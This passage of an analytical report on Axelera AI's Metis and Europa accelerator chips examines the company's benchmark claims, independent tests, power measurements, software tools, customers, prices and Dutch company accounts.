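*Axelera Announces Europa AIPU, Setting New Industry Benchmark for AI Accelerator Performance* (Axelera AI, 2025) claimed that Europa delivers 3 to 5 times the performance per watt and per dollar of the leading products in its category. Botija made the comparison with GPUs. On its current product page, the company still claims 3 to 5 times the performance per dollar but has reduced the per-watt claim to 2 to 3 times. Elsewhere on the page, it advertises more than 8 times the tokens per second per dollar.

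The page includes a chart for three language models, with the first of two unnamed competitors set to 1:

| Model | Europa, per watt | Europa, per dollar | Second competitor, per watt | Second competitor, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.3 | 3.09 | 1.29 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.37 | 4.54 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 2.23 | 3 | 1.09 | 1.1 |

Europa's lead on the smallest model shrinks to 1.8 times per watt and 2.4 times per dollar against the better of the two competitors. A group of four Europa chips has a larger lead per dollar, up to 6.11 times for the 70-billion-weight model, but a slightly smaller one per watt. No bar in the chart shows a lead as high as 8 times.

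The chart also includes a score for the 70-billion-weight model on a single chip, although Axelera rates one chip for at most 32 billion weights. The model's weights would fit in 64 gigabytes at INT4, so the result is possible, but it may have been calculated rather than measured.

According to a footnote, the data come from Axelera's internal tests and competitors' published results. The footnote links to Nvidia's results for Llama 3.1 8B, so at least one competitor is probably an Nvidia GPU. The page does not give the number of users, the length of their contexts or the number format. In the calculation for Llama 3 8B, the number of users alone changed the total speed 14-fold, so a comparison means little unless both chips ran under the same conditions.

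For vision, the page compares Europa with a third unnamed product. Europa processes 13,168 images a second with ResNet-50, while the competitor processes 10,538. With YOLOv5m, Europa processes 1,870 and the competitor 1,001. Across five vision models, Europa is between 1.25 and 3 times as fast. Its advantage in speed per dollar is larger, at 5 to 11 times, because Axelera assumes a much lower price for Europa. Dividing the speeds by the speeds per dollar gives assumed prices of about $500 for Europa and $2,000 for the competitor.

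That $2,000 matches the price of Nvidia's L4 data-centre card in Eleftheriou's slides, but it is unclear from the page whether the L4 is the rival product. It is also unclear whether the $500 is for a bare chip or a finished card. If it is for a chip and the rival's price is for a card, the comparison is skewed in Axelera's favour, because the $500 would not include the memory and circuit board that a customer also needs to buy.

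The per-watt comparisons do not show how much power the rest of the system uses. xpu.pub expects most customers to pair Europa with an Intel-type processor, which would offset some of the saving. For example, if the accelerator draws 45 watts and the host draws 100, halving the accelerator's power reduces the total by about 16%.

Axelera is more specific about rivals when it sells Metis. In slides for a European Space Agency event in May 2026, Axelera AI (2026) claimed that Metis processes more frames per second than Hailo's chips and uses a fraction of the power of Nvidia's. The slide lists 5 watts for real-time inference, but the figure in the presenter's notes is under 3 watts, compared with 15 to 60 watts for Nvidia's Jetson modules. The difference between 3 and 5 watts matters for drones and binoculars, two of the uses in the notes. Baltieri and Peruzzi were able to test Metis against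 rival chips but could not get Europa hardware in time.

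## What independent tests of the Metis chip found

Baltieri and Peruzzi, of Covision Lab in Bressanone, Italy, published their comparison of AI accelerators in September 2026. They described eleven accelerators but tested only six. Metis, the Hailo-8 and EdgeCortix's Sakura II were dedicated AI chips, and the other three were Qualcomm processors with built-in accelerators. Their baseline was the RTX A5000, an Nvidia workstation GPU, also running at INT8.

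The tests covered twelve image-recognition networks with 2.5 million to 89 million weights. Ten are convolutional and two use transformers. Each takes a small picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The researchers sent the chips pictures already converted into numbers, so the measured speeds don't include decoding or resizing video.

| Device | Models that ran, of 12 | ResNet-50, images per second | Rated power |
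|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX A5000 | 12 | 2,844 | 230 W |
| Qualcomm IQ-9075 | 12 | 1,148 | Not given separately |
| Qualcomm QCS6490 | 12 | 238 | Not given separately |
| Qualcomm QCS8550 | 11 | 690 | Not given separately |
| Hailo-8 | 8 | 771 | 2.5 W |
| EdgeCortix Sakura II | 8 | 507 | 8 W |
| Axelera Metis | 6 | 516 | 8 to 15 W |

Metis ran fewer of the models than any other device. It ran four sizes of ResNet and two small networks for phones, MNASNet and MobileNetV4. It failed on EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV3-Small, ConvNeXt-Tiny, ResNeXt-101 and both transformers. These models would not compile or run because they used operations the chip did not support or needed too much memory. In their summary, Baltieri and Peruzzi say Metis has the same limits as the Hailo-8, but the Hailo-8 ran ResNeXt-101 and ViT-Tiny, which Metis could not.

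On the six models that Metis did run, the A5000 was 3.4 to 6.4 times as fast, but it also has a far higher power rating. Dividing the ResNet-50 speeds by rated power gives 34 to 65 images a second per watt for Metis and about 12 for the A5000, so Metis is roughly three to five times as efficient on this measure.

That estimate is rough because Baltieri and Peruzzi did not measure power during the runs. Their conclusion that Metis and the Hailo-8 offer the best performance per watt is therefore based on data sheets. The A5000 was processing about one image at a time, which rarely keeps a large GPU busy, so it may have drawn well under 230 watts. It also reached 3,631 images a second when the researchers quantized the model with another Nvidia tool.

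Metis's speed is low for its peak rating of 214 TOPS. ResNet-50 needs about 8.2 billion operations per picture, so 516 pictures a second is 4.2 trillion operations a second, or 2% of that peak. The same calculation gives about 10% for the A5000 and 24% for the Hailo-8. Either the test used Metis unusually inefficiently, or the figure of 516 does not measure the whole chip's speed.

### One chip or one core

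Baltieri and Peruzzi also tested Metis in a configuration four times as large. The speedup ranged from 3.68 times for ResNet-101 to 4.60 times for ResNet-34. In one passage they describe this configuration as a card with four Metis chips and a combined peak of 856 TOPS, but in another they attribute the speedup to four cores. Axelera sells a card with up to four Metis chips, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but each chip also has four cores. The 516 could therefore be the speed of a whole chip or of one of its cores.

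The speeds Axelera publishes for customers in its *Model Zoo* help settle this. They are for one chip on a PCIe card and, unlike the Covision results, include decoding and resizing a video.

| Network | Covision, single | Covision, fourfold | Axelera, one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1,131 | 4,552 | 3,598 |
| ResNet-34 | 580 | 2,668 | 2,109 |
| ResNet-50 | 516 | 2,211 | 1,825 |
| ResNet-101 | 330 | 1,215 | 986 |
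| MobileNetV4, small | 1,581 | 6,331 | 4,591 |

On all five networks, the fourfold speed is 21% to 38% above Axelera's figure for one chip, which is about what one would expect from a single chip that doesn't have to wait for video. If the fourfold results came from four fully used chips, each would have run at only about a third of Axelera's published speed.

Mario Bergeron bought his own Metis module, a small plug-in card with one chip. In *Measuring the Power Efficiency of Axelera Metis* (2026), he reported about 2,050 images a second on ResNet-50 with all four cores working. That averages about 513 per core, almost the same as Covision's 516.

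Running a network on one core is also normal. In silicondoritos' *ZED X + Metis benchmarks (Orin NX 16GB)*, a developer's test with a live camera, two small object detectors ran with one frame on each core, while a large one ran on a single core.

Covision's 516 images a second could also have come from the whole chip receiving images too slowly. In *Reproducing the Model Zoo benchmarks* (2026), a thread on Axelera's forum, Bergeron reported that his module at first processed only 351 images a second. Moving some of the image preparation to his computer's graphics processor raised this to 717, and feeding the chip four videos at once brought it to 2,055. But the Covision test skipped most of the preparation that slowed Bergeron's, so its result more likely came from a single core.

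It makes a large difference to the result:

| ResNet-50 on one Metis chip | If 516 is a whole chip | If 516 is one core |
|---|---|---|
| Images per second | 516 | About 2,200 |
| Share of the chip's 214 TOPS | 2% | 8.5% |
| Speed compared with the A5000 | 18% | 78% |
| Images per second per rated watt | 34 to 65 | 147 to 276 |

Neither reading is exact. Four times the hardware should not make ResNet-34 run 4.60 times as fast, so conditions probably differed a little between the two runs. The card may actually have held four chips with one core working on each, which would give the same speeds but use more power. Baltieri and Peruzzi could settle this by publishing their settings.

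### Other problems in the Covision study

Baltieri and Peruzzi praise the Hailo-8 for its speed with several image streams. They report that it processed 4,625 images a second on ResNet-50 with six streams. That would take about 38 trillion operations a second, which is more than the chip's peak of 26 trillion. Their six-stream results for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 would need roughly 55 and 50 trillion.

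They attribute the gain to the chip's design. The Hailo-8 works like an assembly line, with a different part of the network in each section, so it can process several pictures at once. But it was already doing this with one stream. Each picture took 5.02 milliseconds, so a chip that handled them one by one would have finished 199 a second. The Hailo-8 finished 771, which means it had about four in progress at a time.

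For five of the eight models, the six-stream speed is also within 0.1% of six times the single-stream speed. Real measurements seldom come out so evenly. Perhaps the test program recorded the chip's total speed once for each stream and then added up the six copies.

The researchers discuss a different discrepancy, between their ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 speeds and Hailo's published benchmarks. They suggest that Hailo used lighter versions of the two networks, but say they have not fully confirmed the reason. A lighter network could explain why Hailo's published speeds were higher, but not how the heavier version ran faster than the chip's peak allows. They don't report a similar comparison for Metis, where Axelera's published ResNet-50 speed is 3.5 times their single figure.

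Which chip looks faster depends on these two uncertainties. Without the six-stream results, the Hailo-8 beats the single Metis figure on five of the six models that both chips ran, but loses to the fourfold Metis figure on all six.

Baltieri and Peruzzi also write that all three dedicated chips failed on transformers, and they treat this as a basic limitation of such hardware. Yet they list the Hailo-8 running the transformer ViT-Tiny at 94 images a second. All three chips did fail on the other transformer, Tiny-ViT, but they also failed on two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-Tiny and EfficientNet-B0, so unsupported operations are a problem for both kinds of network.

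The study has no accuracy results for Metis, and those for the A5000 look odd. ResNet-18 scored 94.9% and ConvNeXt-Tiny 55.3%, although ConvNeXt-Tiny is newer and normally much more accurate. On ImageNet, the usual test for these networks, ResNet-18 scores about 70%. An easier set of images could explain ResNet-18's high score, but not why ConvNeXt-Tiny did so badly.

None of this affects the finding that half the models failed on Metis when the testers ran them. The speeds should be treated with more caution, and the single Metis figure is not a sound basis for choosing between chips.

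### What Metis draws in use

Baltieri and Peruzzi took their power figures from data sheets, whereas Bergeron measured power with a sensor in the module's power supply. Over four runs of ResNet-50, the module drew an average of 7.6 watts while processing about 2,050 images a second, or 270 images a second per watt. This is close to the top of the range for the Covision result if that result is for one core.

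At 2,050 images a second, Metis performed about 17 trillion operations a second (TOPS), or 8% of its peak. The module delivered 2.2 TOPS per watt, somewhat less than the 3.2 that Eleftheriou's figures imply for the chip.

Bergeron measured 17% more images a second than the 1,756 that Axelera's technical documentation then listed for the module, probably because his computer prepared the images faster. Axelera now lists 1,849.

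Axelera's product page advertised up to 3,200 images a second and 614 images a second per watt, more than twice the efficiency Bergeron measured. He asked about the difference in *Reproducing the FPS/W benchmark claim* (2026), another thread on the company's forum. An Axelera employee replied that the 3,200 was probably the speed of the chip alone, excluding the time needed to prepare images or move them from the host computer. Axelera later told Bergeron that its per-watt figure excludes the power used by the memory and the connection to the host.

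Anyone buying a module has to power those parts too, so 270 is the more useful number for them. An earlier report, *Axelera AI's Compact M.2 Accelerator Promises 214 TOPS of Compute*, had linked the 3,200 figure to the module itself, which made the distinction easy to miss.

Even with these exclusions, Axelera's own figures do not agree. A speed of 3,200 at 614 per watt implies the chip draws 5.2 watts, while Eleftheriou's 2024 slides imply 8 watts at nearly the same speed. Better software or a different voltage could explain the difference, but the forum thread ended without anyone describing the method.

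Bergeron's Metis module drew 3.1 watts when idle, about six times the Hailo-8's 0.5 watts, partly because it has separate memory chips and a fan. The Hailo-8 module has no separate memory. For a battery-powered camera that spends most of the day waiting for motion, the Hailo-8's lower idle power could matter more than Metis's higher speed.

Bergeron tested only one module with one network. But he published his commands, logs and measuring software, so his result is easier to check than the Covision study or Axelera's advertisements.

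### A comparison that Axelera paid for

Security cameras usually run object detectors rather than image classifiers such as ResNet-50, which are convenient for tests. In 2025, the technology analyst firm HotTech tested seven detectors on 14 full-HD video streams at once. It compared a Metis PCIe card and a smaller Metis module with four Nvidia GPUs and a Hailo-8 module.

Axelera commissioned and paid for Hot Tech Vision and Analysis' study, *AI Accelerators for Machine Vision*, as HotHardware's *AI Start-Up Axelera Dominates Machine Vision Benchmarks With Efficient, Fast Accelerators* disclosed. Axelera's web page for the study calls it an independent report and does not mention the payment.

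The Metis PCIe card was the fastest device on all seven detectors. It was more than twice as fast as any rival on YOLOv5m and 50% faster than the best Nvidia card, the RTX A4000, on YOLOv8s. The Metis module was faster than the Hailo-8 on every detector, but the A4000 was at least 20% faster than the module on three of them. The A4000's largest lead over the module was 32%, on YOLOv5s.

HotTech measured power at the wall socket, so its results cover the whole computer. With the PCIe card, the computer used less than one joule per frame on five of the seven detectors. The Metis chip itself uses about 0.02 joules per frame on YOLOv5m, according to Eleftheriou's figures. Most of the energy therefore probably went to other parts of the computer, including the processor, which was decoding and re-encoding 14 videos. A faster accelerator spreads that energy over more frames, so Metis's lead in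 efficiency comes partly from its lead in speed.

The software was more polished on some devices than on others. For Metis, HotTech used a demonstration program that Axelera supplies for this task, and spent about two hours adding its own measurements. For the Hailo-8, the testers spent about 12 hours adapting a sample program that could handle only one input at a time. They spent 28 to 32 hours writing their own program for the GPUs, because Nvidia's video software had no ready-made versions of the chosen detectors. An experienced Nvidia developer might have got better performance from the same cards. But a customer without such a developer would face the same work, so the difference in effort is a fair point in Axelera's favour.

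The accuracy comparison is much weaker. HotTech looked at sample frames and found that Metis drew more boxes around objects, with higher confidence, but it did not count how many boxes were wrong. A detector that mistook shadows for people would also draw more boxes. Axelera's page nonetheless describes this result as "superior detection accuracy".

Bergeron and HotTech both found that Metis runs common vision models quickly on little power. HotTech's ranking of the rivals needs confirmation from a tester who isn't paid by any of the manufacturers.

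### Models that do not run, and Axelera's answer

Axelera AI reports that Metis can run two of the networks that failed in Baltieri and Peruzzi's Covision test, EfficientNet-B0 at 1,386 images a second and MobileNetV3-small at 4,138. Baltieri and Peruzzi may have used older software or slightly different versions of the networks. Axelera has also tuned the settings for the models it publishes, while customers usually bring their own.

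The software is changing so quickly that older tests are out of date. According to Axelera AI's *Voyager SDK release notes v1.9.0*, new scheduling settings alone raised the speed of the small object-detection model YOLOv8n from 377 to 682 frames a second on the same four cores.

A model that runs on Metis may still lose accuracy through quantization. Axelera reports a loss of 0.26 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 2.04 for MobileNetV3-small. YOLO26x-pose, a large network that finds the positions of people's joints, loses 8.19 points from a score of about 73. Axelera also warns in the release notes that MobileNetV3 may be less accurate on some combinations of cards and host computers.

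Axelera's main answer to the compatibility problem is AxScript, a programming language it introduced in September 2026. Until then, customers depended on a compiler that translates convolutional networks automatically. If the compiler did not support an operation, the customer had to change the network or wait for Axelera to add it. With AxScript, developers can write the missing operation themselves.

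Each core in a Metis chip contains several units in a row. Some feed in data, others multiply it or apply activation functions, and the last one stores the result. A developer writes what looks like an ordinary Python function to describe which unit does which job and how data passes between them. The AxScript compiler then divides large grids of numbers into pieces that fit, moves them in and out of memory, and synchronizes the units. The developer can take over any of these tasks to make the program faster.

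Few customers will want to write a whole model this way, so a second tool, AxGraph, automates more of the work. It takes a model exported from PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, and assigns each operation to a part of the chip. It then quantizes the model and builds the program from operations written in AxScript. Peddie (2026) reports in *Axelera opens its AI processor architecture* that customers can add their own operations where AxGraph lacks them.

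Axelera told Peddie that one engineer, helped by AI programming tools, had used the new approach to get the language model Qwen3.5 running in a day. The company estimated that its old process would have taken several weeks. This is promising, because AI tools that write such code well could remove much of Nvidia's advantage in software. But it is the company's own account of one case, and it does not include how fast or accurate the model was after that day's work. Version 1.9 of the software, which Axelera released on 8 October, lists several Qwen3 models but not Qwen3.5.

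Axelera labels its new tools as unfinished. AxScript is "alpha", meaning usable but incomplete, and AxGraph is "experimental", meaning that it may change or be removed without notice. Support for vision transformers and language models is further along, in beta. Axelera still recommends the old compiler for commercial products that run convolutional networks the compiler can handle.

The first results also show that a model can run on Metis but run slowly. Axelera lists ViT-Large, a vision transformer with about 300 million weights, at 8.85 images a second. At roughly 120 billion operations per image, that uses about 0.5% of the chip's peak, compared with 7% for Axelera's own ResNet-50 result. Reading all the weights once at INT8 would take about 9 of the 113 milliseconds spent on each image, so memory is not the main obstacle. Better software might therefore raise the speed considerably,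 though some of the delay may come from operations that the chip's matrix multipliers cannot do.

Language models are closer to the hardware's limit. Qwen3-8B, with about 8 billion weights, produces 2.7 tokens a second on Metis. The chip's memory bandwidth of 34 gigabytes a second limits it to about four at INT8, so even with perfect software it would generate text more slowly than most people read. A model with 1 billion weights reaches about 12 tokens a second, which is fast enough for short instructions to a robot or other machine.

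The twelve Covision models include no object detectors, the largest group in Axelera's published list, so they are not a representative sample of what Axelera's customers run. A factory that wants a standard YOLO detector is unlikely to have trouble, but one with an unusual network should try it on a Metis card before designing a product around the chip.

Axelera launched its Europa chip commercially in September 2026, but no outside test of it appears to have been published by early December. Baltieri and Peruzzi plan to add it to their study once they can get the hardware. Peddie writes that AxScript supports Europa, but according to the notes for version 1.9 of the software, that release does not yet support it. Customers may be using a separate version.

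## Customers, prices and deliveries

Axelera AI reported in its February 2026 release that it was shipping to its 500th customer, and that its customers worked in industries including defence and public safety, industrial manufacturing, retail, farming technology, robotics and security. Vels (2026) reported in *Axelera AI takes on Nvidia with its new Europa chip* that the company had more than 600 customers by September, and Peddie gave the same figure in December. Axelera has not published its revenue or the number of chips it has sold.

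### What a customer count leaves out

In the count of 600 customers, a company that buys one card counts the same as a manufacturer that orders thousands. Axelera sells single cards through a web shop it set up for companies and developers who want to test the chip, according to its *Momentum and milestones*. If the count includes shop customers, it includes Bergeron, who bought one module and measured its power.

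Suppose 599 customers each bought one card for €349, and a 600th bought 10,000 modules at €265 each. That last customer would account for 93% of the revenue, but losing it would only reduce the customer count from 600 to 599.

Axelera has not said whether its customer count includes those who tried the chip and never came back. The count may also include some partners. *Introduction of Axelera AI* (Vieville, 2026), the sales slides for a European Space Agency event in May, gives a single figure of more than 500 "customers and partners". Axelera had about 60 partners by September, so including them would raise the count by roughly a tenth at most.

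Axelera's customer count has grown at an unremarkable rate. The company announced its first shipments in September 2023 and reached 500 customers 29 months later, an average of 17 new ones a month. It then added at least 100 in just under seven months, or about 15 a month. If most of the first 500 arrived after the launch of Metis in November 2024, the pace has slowed considerably. A slowdown would matter little if the newer customers were placing bigger orders, but Axelera hasn't published order sizes.

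In its 2024 Series B announcement, on the University of Bristol site, Axelera claimed a business pipeline of more than $100 million. A pipeline is the estimated value of the deals a sales team is pursuing, and many of those deals never close. Axelera has not reported how much of the $100 million turned into orders.

Repeat orders would be better evidence, because they come from customers who have used the product and still want it. In October 2026, IO+ described Axelera's next step as turning first deployments into larger, repeat orders, which suggests many customers were still at an early stage.

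### Selling through partners

Few customers want a chip on its own. A factory, for example, also needs cameras, a computer and a program that raises an alarm, and Axelera, with about 250 employees, can't build all of that for everyone. In June 2025 it therefore launched a programme called the Partner Accelerator Network with more than 15 participants, according to Axelera AI. The programme had more than 60 by September 2026, according to CRN's *This Nvidia Rival Has Quadrupled Its Partner Roster*.

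The partners do different things. Prodrive Technologies, one of six partners that Axelera AI (2026) announced in February, builds Metis chips into complete servers and cabinets, so each system it sells contains at least one. The Middle Eastern branch of the accounting firm PwC advises clients and may never buy chips itself. Ultralytics, which develops the YOLO object detectors, benefits when its models run on more kinds of hardware.

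Alexis Crowell, Axelera's marketing chief, told CRN that American partners mostly introduce customers to Axelera, which may then handle the sale itself, while European partners more often handle the deal themselves. She said a growing share of sales outside the United States goes through partners but gave no percentage. Partners save Axelera the cost of a large sales force, though they normally keep part of the sale price.

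### Three kinds of user

The best-documented user is WGTech, a 55-person company in Bangalore that builds computer-vision systems for manufacturers. One of its systems monitors safety in a factory, which people had done slowly and unreliably. YOLO detectors running on Metis look for safety violations, which Ultralytics reported fell by 28%. According to Axelera AI's *Why WG Tech Deployed 45 Models Instead of One*, WGTech split the work among 45 models. This suits Metis because each of its four cores can run a different model.

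The 28% is good news for the factory but weak evidence of the chip's quality. Another accelerator that could run the same detectors should find the same violations. Workers may also take more care when they know cameras are checking. Ultralytics and Axelera both sell parts of the system, so they benefit from a good result.

WGTech's founder, Kannan Srinivasagam, told CRN that he chose Axelera over Nvidia because Axelera's products were easier to get and worked better in hot factories, where he said other chips can slow down even with a heat sink. He also valued direct access to Axelera's compiler experts and field engineers.

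Only the advantage in heat looks durable, because it follows from the chip's low power use. The advantage in availability depends on how well Nvidia and others can supply the market, and Crowell also told CRN that shortages at other suppliers had helped Axelera in Europe. Personal help from engineers will be hard to keep up if the number of customers grows much faster than the staff. CRN did not report how many chips WGTech had bought.

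A second user, the Ukrainian defence company DoD Solution, is building onboard computers for drones. A drone that can recognise objects on its own doesn't need to send video to an operator over a radio link that an enemy could jam. Crowell told CRN that Axelera's chips do the job on less than 10 watts, while rival products don't fit because they need more power or several cards. This account comes from Axelera, not DoD Solution, and doesn't include the size of the order, which could be for a few prototypes or thousands of drones.

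The third group consists of research and computing centres. Axelera AI's *Axelera Announces Europa AIPU* (2025) includes statements from several of them. SURF, which provides computing services to Dutch universities, was using Metis on a platform for experimental technologies. E4, an Italian computer maker, was testing Metis. Cineca, an Italian supercomputing centre, was ready to host and validate Europa. These were trials, which could lead to large purchases or to none.

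The same announcement includes two industrial computer makers, Advantech of Taiwan and SECO of Italy, that had already built Metis into their products. They are more likely to order steadily than a laboratory is, because they need another chip for each computer they sell. Advantech's Joey Hsu said that the chip's performance and reliability had exceeded expectations. His praise is weaker evidence than an order would be, because it appeared in a supplier's press release and concerned a component his own company was selling.

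### The pitch to defence buyers

Vieville's presentation in May shows how Axelera tries to win defence and aerospace customers. The company offers them a ten-year supply of chips, whereas Nvidia's Jetson modules have a product life of two to three years. According to Vieville, developing a product takes six to twelve months on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after manufacture, but only weeks on Metis.

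The ten-year offer is useful to armies, which keep vehicles and aircraft for decades and don't want to redesign the electronics every few years. But Axelera is only five years old, and whether it can keep the promise depends on its survival and on TSMC continuing to run the 12-nanometre process used for Metis. Buyers could reduce the risk by stockpiling chips.

Vieville also promised "No ITAR risk". ITAR is the set of American arms export rules that let the US government block the sale or resale of equipment containing controlled American parts. A European drone maker that avoids such parts is freer to choose where it sells. The promise does not cover other American export rules, which the United States has applied to chips made abroad with American tools.

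### Europa's late arrival

Axelera announced Europa on 21 October 2025 and said it would begin shipping the chip and its card in the first half of 2026. At the time of the February round, SiliconANGLE reported that the company was still working on the chip, and Reuters reported that Axelera planned to launch it before June. In May, Vieville was still telling defence customers "M.2 today, Europa tomorrow" (M.2 is the small module that carries Metis). Axelera launched Europa commercially on 15 September and said it was shipping, according to Peddie.

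Europa therefore launched eleven weeks after the end of the period Axelera had originally given. Neither Vels nor Peddie reported a reason, and Axelera does not appear to have given one publicly. Axelera may have sent samples to a few customers before July, which would technically have kept the October promise.

An eleven-week delay is minor for a new chip. SiPearl's Rhea1 was five years late. If each of Axelera's 250 employees costs €100,000 a year, salaries for those weeks came to about €5 million. Axelera may have lost more in sales, since a company that needed servers in July could have bought Nvidia's instead.

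Axelera launched Europa with support from Dell and Supermicro, two large server makers. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Axelera AI lance une puce pour l'inférence IA*, the smaller Europa card, the Edge 232p, was validated in one Dell system, the XE5, and one Supermicro server, the 111AD. Validation, a check that the card works in that machine, makes a purchase easier for a company that already buys from Dell, but it does not mean that Dell has ordered any cards.

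Le Monde Informatique also reported that, according to figures Axelera published at launch, Europa generates 11 tokens a second with Qwen3 32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, while an unnamed comparison platform generates 13.2. Axelera's selling point is efficiency, and it claims up to six times as many tokens per watt as some GPU systems. If the 11 tokens are for one user on one chip at INT4 precision, Europa is at 88% of the 12.5 tokens a second that its memory bandwidth allows. In that case, better software could do little to close the gap, except through techniques such as having a small model guess upcoming tokens.

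### What the cards cost

Peddie found store prices for Metis products ranging from €264.95 to €1,877.95. The table shows four prices from Axelera's own shop.

| Product | Metis chips | List price | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded 110m, without cooling | 1 | €264.95 | €265 |
| Edge 130p, 2 GB of memory | 1 | €348.95 | €349 |
| Edge 130p, 16 GB of memory | 1 | €706.95 | €707 |
| Server 150p, 16 GB of memory | 4 | €1,877.95 | €469 |

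The cheapest product needs a cooler, which the buyer has to add. Axelera AI's *Axelera Embedded 110m* warns that the chip gets very hot without one. At the top of the range, Axelera AI's *Axelera Server 150p* describes a single card that can handle dozens of cameras. Of the two Edge 130p cards, the one with 14 gigabytes more memory costs €358 more, a difference larger than the price of the cheapest module.

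Large customers probably pay less than these prices. Axelera AI's *Axelera Edge 130p* describes the €706.95 price as a temporary discount for testing and prototyping, and asks anyone who wants three or more cards to get in touch. Axelera AI's *Axelera Edge 130p 2GB* tells developers that few units of the 2-gigabyte version are available because the company is filling volume orders. This is one of the few public signs of bulk buying, although the cards could also be scarce because the company made few of them.

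Europa has no public price. Axelera negotiates each contract, and Peddie expects prices to emerge with the first public tenders. Axelera's performance comparison implies a price of about $500, for either a chip or a card.

### How many cards make $250 million

The Metis prices show roughly how much Axelera would have to sell to match its February round. NL Times' *Eindhoven’s Axelera AI raises €211 million for energy-efficient AI chips* (2026) converted the $250 million to €211 million, a rate of about $1.18 to the euro.

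| | Cheapest module | Four-chip card |
|---|---|---|
| List price | €264.95 | €1,877.95 |
| Sales needed for €211 million in revenue | 796,000 | 112,000 |
| Average per customer, with 600 customers | 1,327 | 187 |
| Sales needed if half the price goes on production | 1.59 million | 225,000 |

The last row is closer to what investors care about because it shows gross profit, the revenue left after Axelera pays TSMC for wafers and other suppliers for memory, circuit boards and assembly. If production costs half the selling price, which is only an assumption, the company has to sell twice as many cards to make €211 million in gross profit as it would to bring in €211 million in revenue.

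Gross profit has to cover salaries, design software and the development of the next chip. On the same assumptions, a yearly payroll of €25 million would use up the gross profit from about 189,000 of the cheapest modules, or 27,000 of the four-chip cards. Volume discounts and partners' commissions would increase the number Axelera has to sell.

Del Maffeo is targeting $100 million in revenue from Japan within five years, according to IO+, with help from the electronics distributor Marubun, which will also give customers technical support. IO+ did not specify whether he meant $100 million a year or in total. At list price, $100 million is equivalent to sales of about 319,000 of the cheapest modules.

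### What the Dutch accounts reveal

Companyweb, which compiles data from company registers, lists the equity of Axelera's Dutch company (what it owns minus what it owes) but has no figure for its turnover.

| End of year | Equity | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €8.6 million | 0 |
| 2022 | €15.4 million | 0 |
| 2023 | €2.5 million | 38 |
| 2024 | €34.5 million | 124 |

The employee counts of zero must be missing data, since Axelera had staff from the start. The later counts probably cover only the Dutch company, because Axelera reported more than 180 employees across all its offices in mid-2024.

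Axelera's equity allows a rough estimate of its losses, because equity rises when a company sells shares and falls when it loses money. Equity fell by €12.9 million in 2023 even though Axelera raised new money that May, so the company almost certainly lost more than that during the year. By the end of 2024 it had raised about $120 million (€109 million) and had €34.5 million of equity left. Its losses since 2021 therefore totalled about €75 million if all the money came from selling shares, and less if some came from loans or grants.

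Losses on this scale are normal for a young chip designer, but Axelera depended heavily on its Series B because, based on the 2023 figure, its equity had nearly run out six months before the round. It could still have had cash from loans at that point.

These accounts also end too early to show how well Metis is selling. Axelera finished the chip's full software only in February 2025 and raised the $250 million a year later. Investors considering the $400 million round reported by Dina can ask to see current sales, but the public cannot. Dutch companies have at most twelve months to file their accounts, so those for 2025 are due by the end of December 2026. They may again omit turnover, which Axelera would have to publish if it listed on a North American stock exchange, as it plans to.
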